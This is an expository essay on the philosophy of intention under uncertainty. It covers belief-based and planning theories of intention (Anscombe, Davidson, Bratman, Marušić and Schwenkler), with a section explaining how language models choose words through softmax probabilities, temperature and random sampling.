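# Intention and uncertainty in agents that do not fully know or settle their choices

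## What it is to intend, and three ways of being uncertain about it

Intention is the state of being set on doing something. It is a central topic in the philosophy of action, which asks what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. It also matters to ethics and law, because blame often depends on what a person meant to do. The easiest agent to describe is one who has decided what to do, expects to succeed, and could say what she is doing if asked. But a person may doubt that she will manage what she attempts, may have settled only the outline of what she will do, or may have chosen something without noticing. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person intends what she does. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise the question in an unusual form, because random draws usually help determine the words they write.

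Intention comes in three forms: intention for the future, intentional action, and the further intention with which someone acts. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates them with the writing of the entry itself. The writer intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, is typing intentionally, and is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence.

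Anscombe thought it implausible that the word has three unrelated meanings here, so a theory of intention ought to explain how the three forms are related. Most philosophers now start with intention as a state of mind. Their main evidence is what Donald Davidson called pure intending, or intending without yet acting. For example, someone can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book. A minority, following Anscombe, start with action and hold that whoever intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however faintly.

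### Intending, wanting and predicting

Intending to do something is more than wanting to do it. Philosophers mostly agree that whoever intends an action also wants it, at least in the thin sense of being moved to pursue it, but a person can want to do something without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with a visit to the dentist, in discussing Michael Bratman, whose planning theory treats intentions as commitments that guide conduct and further reasoning. A person who wants clean teeth and believes that she must go to a dentist to get them can go on wanting and believing this for a year without doing anything about it, until she intends to go. Her intention settles whether she will go, which her desire left open. An intention can settle a choice even when a person wants two options equally. Someone who finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally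 attractive for a holiday can choose Daytona Beach and stop deliberating, without having come to think it the better place.

Predicting is harder to separate from intending, because the same sentence can express either. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, explains Anscombe's proposal with the example of a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." Anscombe proposes asking what the speaker would offer in support of the sentence. If the student answers that she has failed every other exam in the course, she has given evidence, and she was predicting. If she answers that she wants to annoy her parents, she has given a reason for failing, and she was expressing an intention. This test does not separate the two perfectly. Speaks notes that she might also answer "Because I always do what I want", which is evidence of a sort, but only if she already intends to fail.

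Intentions and predictions also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in the basket. If list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket (Thompson 1998, *Intention*). An intention is like the shopper's list, and a prediction is like the detective's. Philosophers also dispute whether an intention must come with a belief that one will act, or with what Anscombe called practical knowledge (knowledge of one's own intentional action that does not rest on observing it).

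### One action, several descriptions

People rarely intend everything that is true of what they do. In a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, Anscombe considers a man who is sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a great deal of sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. If someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank and he honestly answers that he was not aware he was doing that, he has no reason to give, because the sawing was not intentional under that description, although it was under the description "sawing a plank". Philosophers therefore call an action intentional *under a description*, and the question "Did he do it intentionally?" has no answer until the questioner specifies a description.

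Anscombe added a refinement that bears on small choices. The squeak is part of what is going on, and the man can know about the sawing without noticing the squeak. Sawing oak, however, is the same act as sawing the plank. Likewise, writing a sentence with "large" where "big" would have served is the same act as writing the sentence, described in more detail.

Knowing that a description is true of one's action does not settle whether one intends the action so described. In another of Anscombe's cases, a man pumps water into a house, learns that the water is poisoned, and carries on, saying that he doesn't care about the poison and is only doing his job. By her criterion, that reply does not show that he poisons the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds instead that he does poison them intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants their deaths. On this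 view, acting intentionally and intending are distinct, and an agent who is unsure of what she is doing might do one without the other.

### Three uncertainties

Davidson described a man who tries to make ten carbon copies at once as he writes. He does not know whether the pressure of his pen is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies, apparently on purpose, but he knows only that he is trying. He has decided what to do and is doing his best to do it, so his doubt is about success. Such doubt can also start before the person acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person intends to mail some bills on the way to work but does not believe that he will, because he knows how forgetful he is.

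The traveller bound for Daytona Beach is uncertain for a different reason. She has not yet settled how long to stay or which hotel to book. This is not a fault, because on Bratman's theory plans are typically partial and people fill them in as the time approaches.

A woman writes to her landlord about a "large" crack in the kitchen wall. "Big" would have done as well, and she chose between the words without noticing. An hour after posting the letter, she cannot say which word she used, though she has nothing left to decide and no doubt that she wrote what she meant to write.

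Each kind of uncertainty has a different remedy. The man with the carbon paper can lift the sheets and look. The traveller has to make up her mind, and looking does not help her do that. The letter-writer would have to reread her letter, learning of her own choice as any other reader would. A single action can involve all three kinds. Someone giving a toast may doubt that it will go down well, not yet have decided how to end it, and fail to notice half the words she has chosen.

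Two terms are useful for the smaller cases, though neither is standard in the literature. A *micro-choice* is a small selection that an agent makes while carrying out a larger action, such as writing "large" rather than "big". A *partly determined choice* is one in which some of what the agent will do is settled and the rest is open or left to chance. Examples are the half-planned holiday and a decision to phone one of two friends and toss a coin for which. Some choices are both, but a writer can weigh a single adjective for a minute and settle it completely, and a partly determined choice can concern something as large as a career. Many micro-choices are also cases of *picking*, the established word for selecting one of several options with no reason to prefer it.

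### How a language model writes

A language model produces text by repeating one short procedure. Its unit is the token, a word or piece of a word (punctuation marks count too), and it works with a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, set out the steps:

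1. The neural network takes the text so far as input and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.
3. A separate piece of software, the sampler (also called the decoder), draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
4. The program appends that token to the text, and the procedure starts again from the longer text.

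*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one round of text generation with a toy vocabulary. The text so far is "The dog chased", and the only candidates are "cat", "ball" and "car", with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The sampler can then generate a random number between 0 and 1 and pick "cat" if it is below 0.659, "ball" if it is from 0.659 up to 0.901, and "car" otherwise. About one time in ten, the sampler picks "car", and the network computes its next scores from text that includes that word.

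Temperature, written T, is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they again add up to one:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ_j p(j)^(1/T)

Here p(i) is the original probability of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) gives the rule in this form. Hydari and Iqbal instead divide every score by T before applying softmax. The result is the same because each probability is proportional to e raised to the power of the token's score, and the constant of proportionality cancels in the rescaling.

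Suppose "large" has probability 0.6 and "big" has 0.4, with no other candidates. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the sampler squares both numbers to get 0.36 and 0.16, then divides each by their sum of 0.52. The new probabilities are about 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 2 it takes square roots, and the gap narrows to about 0.55 and 0.45. At T = 0.1 the sampler picks "large" about 98 times in 100. If the random number for a single draw is 0.65, the model writes "big" at T = 1 and "large" at T = 0.5, although the network computed the same scores.

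A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so implementations usually take the most probable token every time instead, a method called greedy decoding. Samplers may also discard all but the most probable tokens before drawing one. Users do not always control these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user supplies.

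*Power-SMC* (2026) points out that lowering the temperature is generally not the same as favouring the most probable complete texts, because the sampler rescales probabilities at every token rather than once over the whole sequence. Suppose a text begins with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. Each complete text that begins with A then has probability 0.06, while the single text that begins with B has 0.4. At T = 0.5, the sampler starts with A about 69% of the time, but squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the complete texts would start with B about 82% of the time. A model's most likely next token may therefore not be the start of its most likely complete text.

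The network computes the scores, which alone determine the probabilities at T = 1. It draws nothing at random, so with the same weights, text and numerical conditions it computes the same scores. The sampler adjusts for temperature and makes the draw. The draw is random only for practical purposes, since the number normally comes from a deterministic algorithm. An engineer who restores that algorithm's starting state and keeps everything else fixed will get the same text back. Commercial services make this harder, because the way they batch requests can shift the probabilities slightly. In the next round, the network receives the chosen token but not the random number that selected it.

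In the working terms above, the choice between "large" at 0.6 and "big" at 0.4 is a partly determined micro-choice, because the network fixes the probabilities and a random draw selects the word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model therefore does nothing except predict tokens. The inference fails because later training adapts a model to purposes other than prediction, and because the objective a system was trained on doesn't fully describe what the system does. A network that emits one token at a time might still have settled much about the rest of the sentence, and finding out whether it has takes experiments on trained models.

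## The view that intending requires knowing or believing one will act

Many philosophers accept the *belief condition*, the claim that a person cannot intend to do something without believing that she will do it. *Cognitivism about intention* is the family of views on which intending involves such a belief or is nothing more than one. If the belief condition is true, Davidson's man with the carbon paper does not intend to make ten copies, even if he presses hard, because he doubts that his pen is marking the bottom sheet.

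### The case for the belief condition

In the late 1950s Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire each argued that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows she is doing it. In an example that Levy quotes in *Why Cognitivism?* (2018), Anscombe is opening a window when someone calls out to ask what she is doing. She answers "opening the window" straight away, without watching her own movements to work out what they are causing.

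Anscombe thought that this practical knowledge comes with acting for reasons. On her view, an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" is a request for the agent's reason. The agent can answer only if she knows that she is doing the thing in question. The man sawing Smith's plank did not know that the plank was Smith's, so he could not give a reason for sawing Smith's plank. An agent can know what she is doing without consciously thinking about it.

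Philosophers usually assume that knowing something involves believing it. So if acting intentionally involves knowing what one is doing, it also involves believing that one is doing it, and a natural extension is that intending to do something later involves believing that one will. A belief about one's own action would then be common to intentional action, intention for the future and the further intention with which someone acts. Kieran Setiya, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention and is a party to this dispute, presents this unity as the idea's attraction. Anscombe may not have wanted that extension, since she contrasted intention with ordinary belief, as in her example of the shopper and the detective.

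The way people talk about their plans also supports the belief condition. In *Intention and Uncertainty*, a 1971 lecture published by the British Academy in 1973, Paul Grice imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. When a friend says he will enjoy it, the man replies that he may not be there. The friend is puzzled, and the man explains that the police are going to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The friend replies that he should have said he intended to go if he was not in prison, or that he aimed to go. Grice concluded that saying without qualification that someone intends to do something suggests that he has no real doubt he will do it.

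People also state their intentions in the same words they use for beliefs. A woman who has decided to leave says "I am going to leave", which looks like a plain assertion about the future. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing* (2018), take this as evidence that the intention and the belief are one state of mind. They ask what else she could say to express the intention without a belief.

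Defenders of this view also find support in how people answer questions about their own future. A friend who wants to share a hotel room at a wedding asks Daniel whether he will be there. He would usually consider the cost of the journey, whether he would enjoy himself and whether he ought to go, rather than estimate the odds. Once he has decided whether to go, he has his answer. If his intention is itself a belief about what he will do, he does not need to infer that belief from his decision.

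Cognitivists can also explain why intentions have to be consistent with beliefs. Suppose a traveller intends to spend the first week of June in Daytona Beach, also intends to spend that week in Poughkeepsie, and knows that she cannot do both. She is irrational, although she would not be if she merely wanted to do both. If intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, she is irrational because her beliefs contradict each other.

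Cognitivists explain in a similar way why people should intend the means to their ends. If the traveller believes that she will get to Daytona Beach, and that she will get there only by buying a ticket, she ought to believe that she will buy one. Bratman pointed out a gap in this explanation. She could meet this requirement by predicting that she will buy a ticket, without intending to buy one.

Finally, people base plans on other plans. In an example from Marušić and Schwenkler, Petra intends to be in Paris in February, so she arranges to meet friends there and books a bicycle tour to Versailles. These arrangements make sense if she believes she will be in Paris, but they would be puzzling if she thought it an open question.

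### Levy's doubts about the case

Levy argues that none of this evidence requires the belief condition. A student who has not prepared says "I'm going to pass the exam" to reassure himself, and a five-year-old says "I am going to be prime minister" to express a wish, but nobody concludes that hoping or wishing for something involves believing it will happen. Perhaps "I am going to leave" expresses an intention much as a groan expresses pain, without asserting anything about the future. If the speaker does assert that she will leave, listeners may assume she believes it because they expect people to believe what they assert, whether or not intending requires belief.

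Levy tests this second explanation with Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining". This is as absurd to think as it is to say. If intending involved believing, it should be equally absurd to decide to do something without believing one will do it, but Levy finds no clear absurdity there. Anscombe described a man who is as sure as he can be that he will give way under torture and is determined not to. It also doesn't sound wrong to say "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it".

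The climber's sentence is very close to the one that baffled the friend in Grice's story. We may react to them differently partly because the climber's doubt is easy to guess at, since mountains are hard to climb, whereas the concert-goer's was unexpected. Marušić and Schwenkler would add that "I intend to" is already a hedge. Someone who says "I will go to Peter's party" treats the matter as settled, while someone who says "I intend to go" typically conveys that he is not entirely sure. The linguistic evidence is therefore compatible with both theories, since cognitivists can take the hedged sentences to express something weaker than a full intention, and their opponents can take them to express full intentions that people hold despite doubt.

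The cognitivist David Velleman asked why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he has no view on whether he will be there. Levy replies that other people rely on Velleman's having told them, and that for his own tentative plans, Velleman need only believe he has a reasonable chance of being there. Levy claims only to have shown that philosophers should suspend judgment on the belief condition until someone produces better grounds for it, not to have refuted it.

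### What makes a belief an intention

A person can believe she will trip over a step without intending to trip. Cognitivists therefore have to say which beliefs about one's own future are intentions. Adding a desire is not enough, because a student might want to fail an exam and believe, from her past marks, that she will, without having decided to fail.

In 1976, Gilbert Harman held that an intention is a belief reached through practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. But people also form intentions on the spur of the moment, for no particular reason. Harman later described an intention by its role, as a belief about one's own action that can guide and motivate the action through practical thought.

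Velleman tried to explain how a belief could motivate action. In 1989 he argued that people want to know what they are doing, which gives them a motive to do what they expect to do. A woman who expects to take a walk is moved to take it, since staying at home would prove her wrong about herself. On this account, her intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment in this way and represents itself as doing so. Bratman objected that the same motive would attach to too many beliefs. For example, a speaker who expects to mispronounce a word would be just as strongly moved to mispronounce it.

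Marušić and Schwenkler define intention by adapting Anscombe's test for the student who expects to fail her exam. On their definition, a belief that one will do something is an intention if one holds it in light of considerations that make the action seem worthwhile. This doesn't require a special motive. The person need not have deliberated, and she may answer "for no reason" when someone asks why. Velleman treats practical reasoning as a kind of theoretical reasoning, which is reasoning about what is true. Marušić and Schwenkler distinguish the two because they think both can end in the belief "I will do it" but support it in different ways.

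Other cognitivists see a closer or looser connection between intention and belief. *Intention as Belief* (2021) proposes that, in the basic case, intending to do something, believing one is going to do it and actually being about to do it are the same thing. *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* defends a looser connection, on which an intention always comes with a belief but is not even partly made up of it. Hauthaler (2023), in *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, rejects Marušić and Schwenkler's position, arguing that it fails to account for several features of intention and of how people express it.

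### Intention without belief

All these versions have trouble with people who seem to intend things that they do not believe they will do. Davidson's carbon copier is the standard example. Setiya added a patient who is recovering from paralysis and is not sure whether he can clench his fist yet. With his hand anaesthetised and behind his back, he tries, and the fist closes. He cannot see or feel it, so he may not believe that he is clenching it. Yet he seems to be clenching it intentionally, just as he intended. The copier knows what his hand is doing and doubts only the result on paper, whereas the patient is unsure even of a simple bodily movement.

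Harman and Velleman reply that people in such cases intend only to try. The copier knows that he is trying to make ten copies, so his intention and his belief match. But if he intended only to try, he would have done everything he intended even if every sheet below the first turned out blank, and he would hardly agree that he had. The reply fails more plainly for the man who intends to mail his bills on the way to work but expects to forget. Mailing them would be easy if he remembered, but if he forgets, he will not try, so he does not believe that he will try. Levy says of a similar case of Bratman's that doubt about whether one will do something carries over to whether one will try to do it.

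Michael Thompson and others influenced by Anscombe answer that the copier does know what he is doing, because an action can be in progress without ever being completed. A woman can be crossing the road even though a car is about to hit her. Likewise, the copier is making ten copies and knows it, even if he is not sure that they are going through the first time. Levy gives further examples in which an action remains in progress despite a pause or a mistake. A man reading a newspaper on the couch may be making bread, if he is waiting for the dough to rise. Someone who means to make breakfast tea but picks up a chamomile bag by mistake can still be making breakfast tea, provided he notices and swaps it.

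This reply works well for the copier but less well for the patient, because if his nerves did not respond at all, it is hard to see in what sense he would be clenching his fist. It barely helps with intentions about the future, which can lapse before the action starts. Levy contrasts a person on her way to the cafeteria, who may well know that she will have soup, with a person who intends to visit a certain café when she is next in Paris. The second person may forget or change her mind, so she does not know that she will go.

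Levy uses the contrast to argue against cognitivism. Cognitivists hold that intending involves a belief about what one is doing or will do, and they use that belief to explain how people know what they are doing. The same explanation implies that people also know what they are going to do, but often they don't. A cognitivist could limit the view to actions already under way, but would then lose the single account of present and future action that made the view attractive.

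### Raised confidence in place of belief

David Pears and Setiya respond to the examples by requiring less than full belief. Pears holds that a person who intends to do something must believe that her intention gives her some probability of doing it. He mentions someone who intends to climb Mount Everest and thinks it extremely difficult. Setiya holds that the person must at least be more confident that she will do it than she would otherwise have been. The copier, the patient and the forgetful man can all meet these requirements.

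Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, argues that with this change, cognitivism fails to explain much of what it was meant to explain. ("Doxasticism" is another name for cognitivism about intention.) Someone might intend to spend next weekend in New York but put the chance that she will be there at 0.4 and, if she is consistent, the chance that she won't at 0.6. Other things being equal, she will be more disposed to plan on fixing her garage door at home than on meeting a friend for dinner in New York. A full belief that she would be in New York would have disposed her to plan on being there, as Petra's belief about Paris did.

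She might still plan on the dinner if she cares enough about it. Suppose that the dinner is worth 10 to her and a working garage door is worth 2, and that either plan is worth nothing if she turns out to be in the wrong place. Planning on the dinner then has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and planning on the repair has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. But her plan then depends on what she values as well as on her confidence, and people may intend something without having made the necessary evaluations. Alonso also thinks that a planner has to treat something as fixed, and that a degree of confidence does not fix anything. Alonso proposes that people plan by relying on their success, an attitude that is neither a belief nor part of the intention. Levy allowed a person to make tentative plans based on a reasonable chance of success. The New York example shows why that may not be enough,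 since someone may think that she has a reasonable chance of going and also a reasonable chance of staying at home.

Requiring only some confidence that one will act, rather than full belief, also weakens the explanation of why intentions should be consistent with beliefs. A person who gives herself a 0.3 chance of doing something gives herself a 0.7 chance of not doing it, which may be high enough for her to believe that she will not. On Pears's version, as Alonso reads it, intention requires only confidence above zero, so she can intend to do it and reasonably believe that she will not. Full-belief cognitivists regard that combination as a contradiction between beliefs, but there is no contradiction in having 0.3 confidence that she will act and 0.7 that she will not.

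Raising the threshold brings back some of the original counterexamples. If intending required confidence above 0.5, a rescuer who has no opinion on whether she will succeed might not count as intending the rescue, because on a common account suspending judgment is compatible with any confidence between 0.33 and 0.66. A threshold of 0.33 would count her as intending it, but confidence of 0.34 is far from believing that she will succeed. Marušić and Schwenkler instead hold that a person who doubts whether she will follow through has only a partial intention, to match her partial belief. That answer works only if intentions can be partial. Without that answer, cognitivists can either keep requiring full belief and deny that the copier and the patient intend what they seem to intend, or accept that they do intend it and lose much of what the belief was supposed to explain.

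### Believing something because one has decided to do it

Grice thought that a person who intends to act is sure that she will, but he objected to the idea that she could acquire this belief simply by deciding. Suppose Daniel decides to go to the wedding because he would enjoy it, and so comes to believe that he will be there. Enjoyment is a good reason to go, but it is not evidence that he will go, just as the pleasure of a sunny day is not evidence that it will be sunny. Grice called this "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Davidson similarly argued that reasons for intending to do something are usually quite different from reasons for believing that one will do it, and he considered this the strongest argument against identifying intention with belief. On Grice's own account, Daniel infers that he will go from what he knows about the state of his will and his abilities. The belief accompanies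 the intention but is not part of it.

Harman and Velleman reply that making the decision provides the evidence. Once Daniel has decided, he knows what he intends and that he tends to do what he intends, so his belief has support that it lacked beforehand. But this reasoning would justify too much. Rae Langton compared it to faith. Suppose a man at the edge of a great chasm has no evidence that he can leap across, though he knows that he would succeed if he believed he would. Believing it would give him evidence, but it is doubtful that he could reasonably form the belief, or form it at all. Setiya answers that the man doesn't know how to jump that far, and that this know-how is what allows someone to form such a belief without first collecting evidence, as when a person who knows how to clench her fist believes that she is clenching it.

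Marušić and Schwenkler question whether Daniel needs evidence of that kind. A belief needs evidence, they argue, if it is meant to reflect a fact that holds whatever the believer thinks. But whether Daniel goes to the wedding is up to him, and as long as it is, evidence about what he will do is bound to be inconclusive. He settles the question "Will I go?" by answering it. They also deny that the benefits of holding a belief can justify it, so their account does not help to justify the belief of the man at the chasm. Daniel's reasons have to show that going is worthwhile, not that believing he will go is worthwhile.

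This is a good answer for the part of the future that Daniel controls, but it does not cover trains, illness or his memory, for which he needs evidence like anyone else. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that a man deciding whether to see a film must consider whether it is showing and whether he can get there in time. Cognitivists also cannot avoid the problem by saying that anyone who thinks she is doing something is, in the relevant sense, doing it. Anscombe rejected that move as a "false avenue of escape".

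### An agent that cannot predict its next act

An agent who cannot predict what she will do next may still later intend it. On Marušić and Schwenkler's account, a deliberating agent is normally in this position, and by making up her mind she acquires the belief that she will act. The belief condition raises a problem when an agent has made up her mind but still does not know which of several things she will do.

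A woman is going to phone one of two friends, Ann or Ben, and will toss a coin to choose between them. Before the toss, she believes she will phone one of them, so she can intend to do that. She does not believe she will phone Ann, and further thought will not help, because the coin will settle it. If intending requires full belief, she does not yet intend to phone Ann. Once she sees the result of the toss, she can form both the belief and the intention. If a machine tossed the coin and dialled at once, she would have no chance to form either before the call. She might learn that she had reached Ann only by hearing her voice. On this view, she would have intended to phone a friend, but never Ann in particular.

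The same is true of her knowledge of what she is doing now. While the machine dials, she knows that she is phoning a friend but not that she is phoning Ann.

If intending requires only raised confidence, the verdict is less clear. Once she has decided to let the coin choose, she gives herself a 0.5 chance of phoning Ann, which is higher than it would otherwise be. That meets both Setiya's requirement and Pears's, and the same is true for Ben. Neither philosopher treats confidence as sufficient for intention, so it does not follow that she intends to phone both. But neither requirement rules out that, before the toss, she intends to phone Ann. With a threshold of 0.33, she could intend to phone Ann if she were drawing lots between two friends, but not among four.

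## The view that intending is a commitment that tolerates doubt

Michael Bratman rejects the belief condition. On his planning theory, a state counts as an intention because of the role it plays in a person's conduct and reasoning, and it can play that role even if she doubts that she will act. Bratman (1987) develops the theory in a book that treats intentions as parts of larger, usually incomplete plans.

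### What an intention does

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons why people make some decisions before the moment of action. Deliberation takes time, and there is often little time when the moment comes, so deciding early lets a person think while she can. People also need to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own at other times, which is hard if nobody decides anything until the last minute.

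For intentions to help with this, they have to control conduct. Someone who intends to take a cab at six, and sees that it is six, will normally at least try to take one. Intentions also have to prompt reasoning about means. Bratman's example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which means he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before weighing any pros and cons. He then compares a cab and a bus after the meeting for speed, convenience and cost. His earlier intentions gave him the problem to solve and narrowed the possible solutions.

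When he first decides to fly on Sunday, he doesn't need to know when he will leave the hotel. Bratman requires a person to fill in her plan only as far as she believes she must at that point to carry it out. It makes sense to leave the rest open, since circumstances may change and she might have to work out the details again. Makowski (2016) points out in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* that some plans, such as becoming a lawyer, are too large for anyone to settle all at once.

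Intentions also resist reconsideration. Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. She might reasonably prefer the quartet if she thought again, but that would take time, and she may have arranged other things around the play. Bratman holds that if the better evening isn't worth that trouble, it is reasonable for her to go to the play, even though she would have chosen the quartet if she had been deciding from scratch. People rarely work this out case by case. They rely on habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering, which Bratman judges by how well they serve a person's rational desires in the long run.

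An agent can resist reconsidering an intention without being stubborn. If the woman learns that the theatre has burned down, she has to reconsider, because she cannot rationally intend to do what she believes she cannot do. Makowski distinguishes inertia, the tendency of an intention to last if nothing disturbs it, from reasonable stability, which includes being ready to reconsider it for good reason.

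### Doubting and disbelieving

None of these roles obviously requires believing that one will succeed. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes intending to stop at a bookstore on the way home. He knows he is absent-minded, especially once he gets on his bicycle and goes into "automatic pilot", so he believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. He still plans to stop, and he can act on that plan by looking up the title he wants and leaving work before the shop closes.

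Bratman thinks that if he believed he would not stop, he could perhaps still intend to stop, but it would normally be irrational. This follows from a demand he calls strong consistency, that it should be possible for a person to carry out all her plans while all her beliefs are true. If Bratman believes that he will ride past the shop, he cannot both carry out his plan and be right, whereas he can do both if he has no belief either way and remembers to stop.

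Cognitivists think that intentions involve beliefs, and they use those beliefs to explain the need for consistency. Bratman explains it by what plans are for. He argues that a plan is a poor tool for coordinating a person's actions if she could not carry it out in the world as she believes it to be.

Bratman's explanation has an advantage when people are wrong about their own intentions. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* reports his argument that such a person can have consistent beliefs and an incoherent plan. Suppose the traveller intends to go to Daytona Beach and knows she must buy a ticket. She wrongly thinks she already intends to buy one, and so believes she will. Her plan lacks a step it needs, even though her beliefs are consistent.

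Bratman also considers a compromise, on which intending to do something requires believing that one is more likely than not to do it. He rejects it because he argues that rational intentions should be able to combine into a larger plan, a norm philosophers call *agglomeration*. If it is rational to intend A and rational to intend B, it should not be irrational to intend both. The compromise violates this norm. Suppose a woman gives herself a 0.6 chance of finishing a report today and, independently, a 0.6 chance of getting to the gym. Her chance of doing both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so she would meet the requirement for each action but not for the two together.

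### The two video games

Bratman rejects the Simple View, the natural-sounding claim that anyone who does something intentionally must intend to do it. One argument against this view relies on the belief condition. The man with the carbon paper makes ten copies intentionally, but he doesn't believe that he is making ten, so he doesn't intend to. A defender of the Simple View can reply that the man must intend to make the copies, since he makes them intentionally, and that the belief condition is therefore false. Bratman also rejects the belief condition, so he argues from strong consistency instead.

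He imagines playing a video game in which he guides a missile towards a target. He is good at such games, but this one is hard and he doubts that he will succeed. He hits the target in the way he was trying to, largely through skill, so he hits it intentionally. The Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, which raises no problem so far.

Next he plays two of these games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so if he intended to hit target 1, he also intended to hit target 2. Having both intentions is not a mistake either, since he could have hit both targets.

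Finally, someone links the games so that hitting both targets is impossible. If both are about to be hit at the same moment, the machines shut down. The player knows this, but there is a reward for hitting either target, and he judges that trying for both improves his chances by enough to justify the risk of a shutdown. He hits target 1, again through skill. The argument against the Simple View then runs:

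1. He hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 was the same, so he intended to hit that as well.
4. He knew that he could not hit both, so these two intentions would make him irrational.
5. He is not irrational, because trying for both was a sensible strategy.

Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target in particular and that the Simple View is false.

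A defender might reply that the player intentionally hit only one of the two targets, which he could consistently intend to do. Bratman accepts this for some similar cases. Suppose a player shoots at a single target whose label is on the back, so she cannot tell whether it is target 1 or target 2. She may intentionally hit one of the targets without intentionally hitting target 1. The same may be true if she has one gun and aims roughly at a pair of targets. In the linked games, however, the player watches each target separately and adjusts each hand to what he sees. He stops trying for target 1 because he sees that he has hit it. Bratman thinks it would be too weak to say that he intentionally hit only "one of the two".

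Another reply is that consistency matters only for intentions about the future. But the player may have planned his day around these games, and his intentions remain part of that plan when he starts to play. People also do not hold beliefs about the present to a lower standard of consistency than beliefs about the future.

### Intentional action without the matching intention

The player must still intend something. Bratman suggests that he might intend to try for each target, to hit each one if he can, or just to hit one of the two. He says that hitting target 1 is in the *motivational potential* of such an intention, meaning that the player could hit target 1 intentionally while carrying it out. Bratman admits that the term only names the difference between what people intend and what they do intentionally, and doesn't explain it. For cases like this one, he offers rough sufficient conditions.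 A person does something intentionally if she wants to do it and for that reason intends to try, does it in carrying out that intention and in the way she was trying to, and succeeds through the relevant skills.

In other cases, too, a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. A marathon runner knows that she will wear down her sneakers, a family heirloom, and thinks about this as she runs. Bratman would say that she wears them down intentionally but doesn't intend to, since she isn't looking for ways to do it, as she would look for ways to reach the track by nine. A skilled basketball player shooting a jump shot may know that he has to stop on his left foot, yet intend only the shot, because people usually plan at a level of detail that suits their skills. If he has injured that foot and notices how he is using it, he may stop on it intentionally, still without having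 intended to.

Bratman argues that the player may do everything he can to hit target 1 without intending to hit it, because intentions also constrain one another. If he intended to hit target 1, he would have to give up any plan that required hitting target 2, but he keeps aiming at both. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but on Bratman's view, trying to get something is not enough for intending to get it.

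### McCann's objection

Bratman still has to account for the further intention with which the player acts, since the player seems to move his left hand with the intention of hitting target 1. Bratman says that the phrase "with the intention of" is ambiguous. It can mean that the player intends to hit the target, or that he is "endeavouring" to hit it, with a desire guiding his efforts. Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that this account multiplies states that resemble intentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention explains, the account also fails to unify the three forms of intention, because it allows a person to act with the intention of doing something she does not intend to do.

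One alternative is to count the guiding desire itself as an intention. The player then intends to hit each target and the Simple View survives, but strong consistency becomes a defeasible demand, one that other considerations can outweigh. A person normally has good reason to keep her intentions consistent, and in the linked games she has a better reason to pursue both targets. (Others say that the player has only a partial intention to hit each.)

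Bratman anticipated this move and replied that the player needs only to try to hit each target. Since the player gains nothing by intending to hit both, he has no excuse for being inconsistent. This reply works only if a person can try to do something without intending to do it. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, reports that some philosophers deny this, and that others take intending to be just having a settled goal. Bratman's reply fails if either group is right.

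Núñez shows that someone who thinks the player rationally intends both hits can still accept a strict rule of consistency. The idea comes from John Broome's work on means and ends. Suppose a woman intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and has to wake at six to do so, but her neighbour's donkey wakes her at six every morning. She need not intend to wake at six, because she will wake then anyway. For this reason, philosophers generally hold that people are required to intend a necessary means only if they believe they won't secure it without intending it. Núñez restricts consistency in a similar way. On his rule, a person who intends one thing must not intend another if she believes that *intending* the second would prevent the first.

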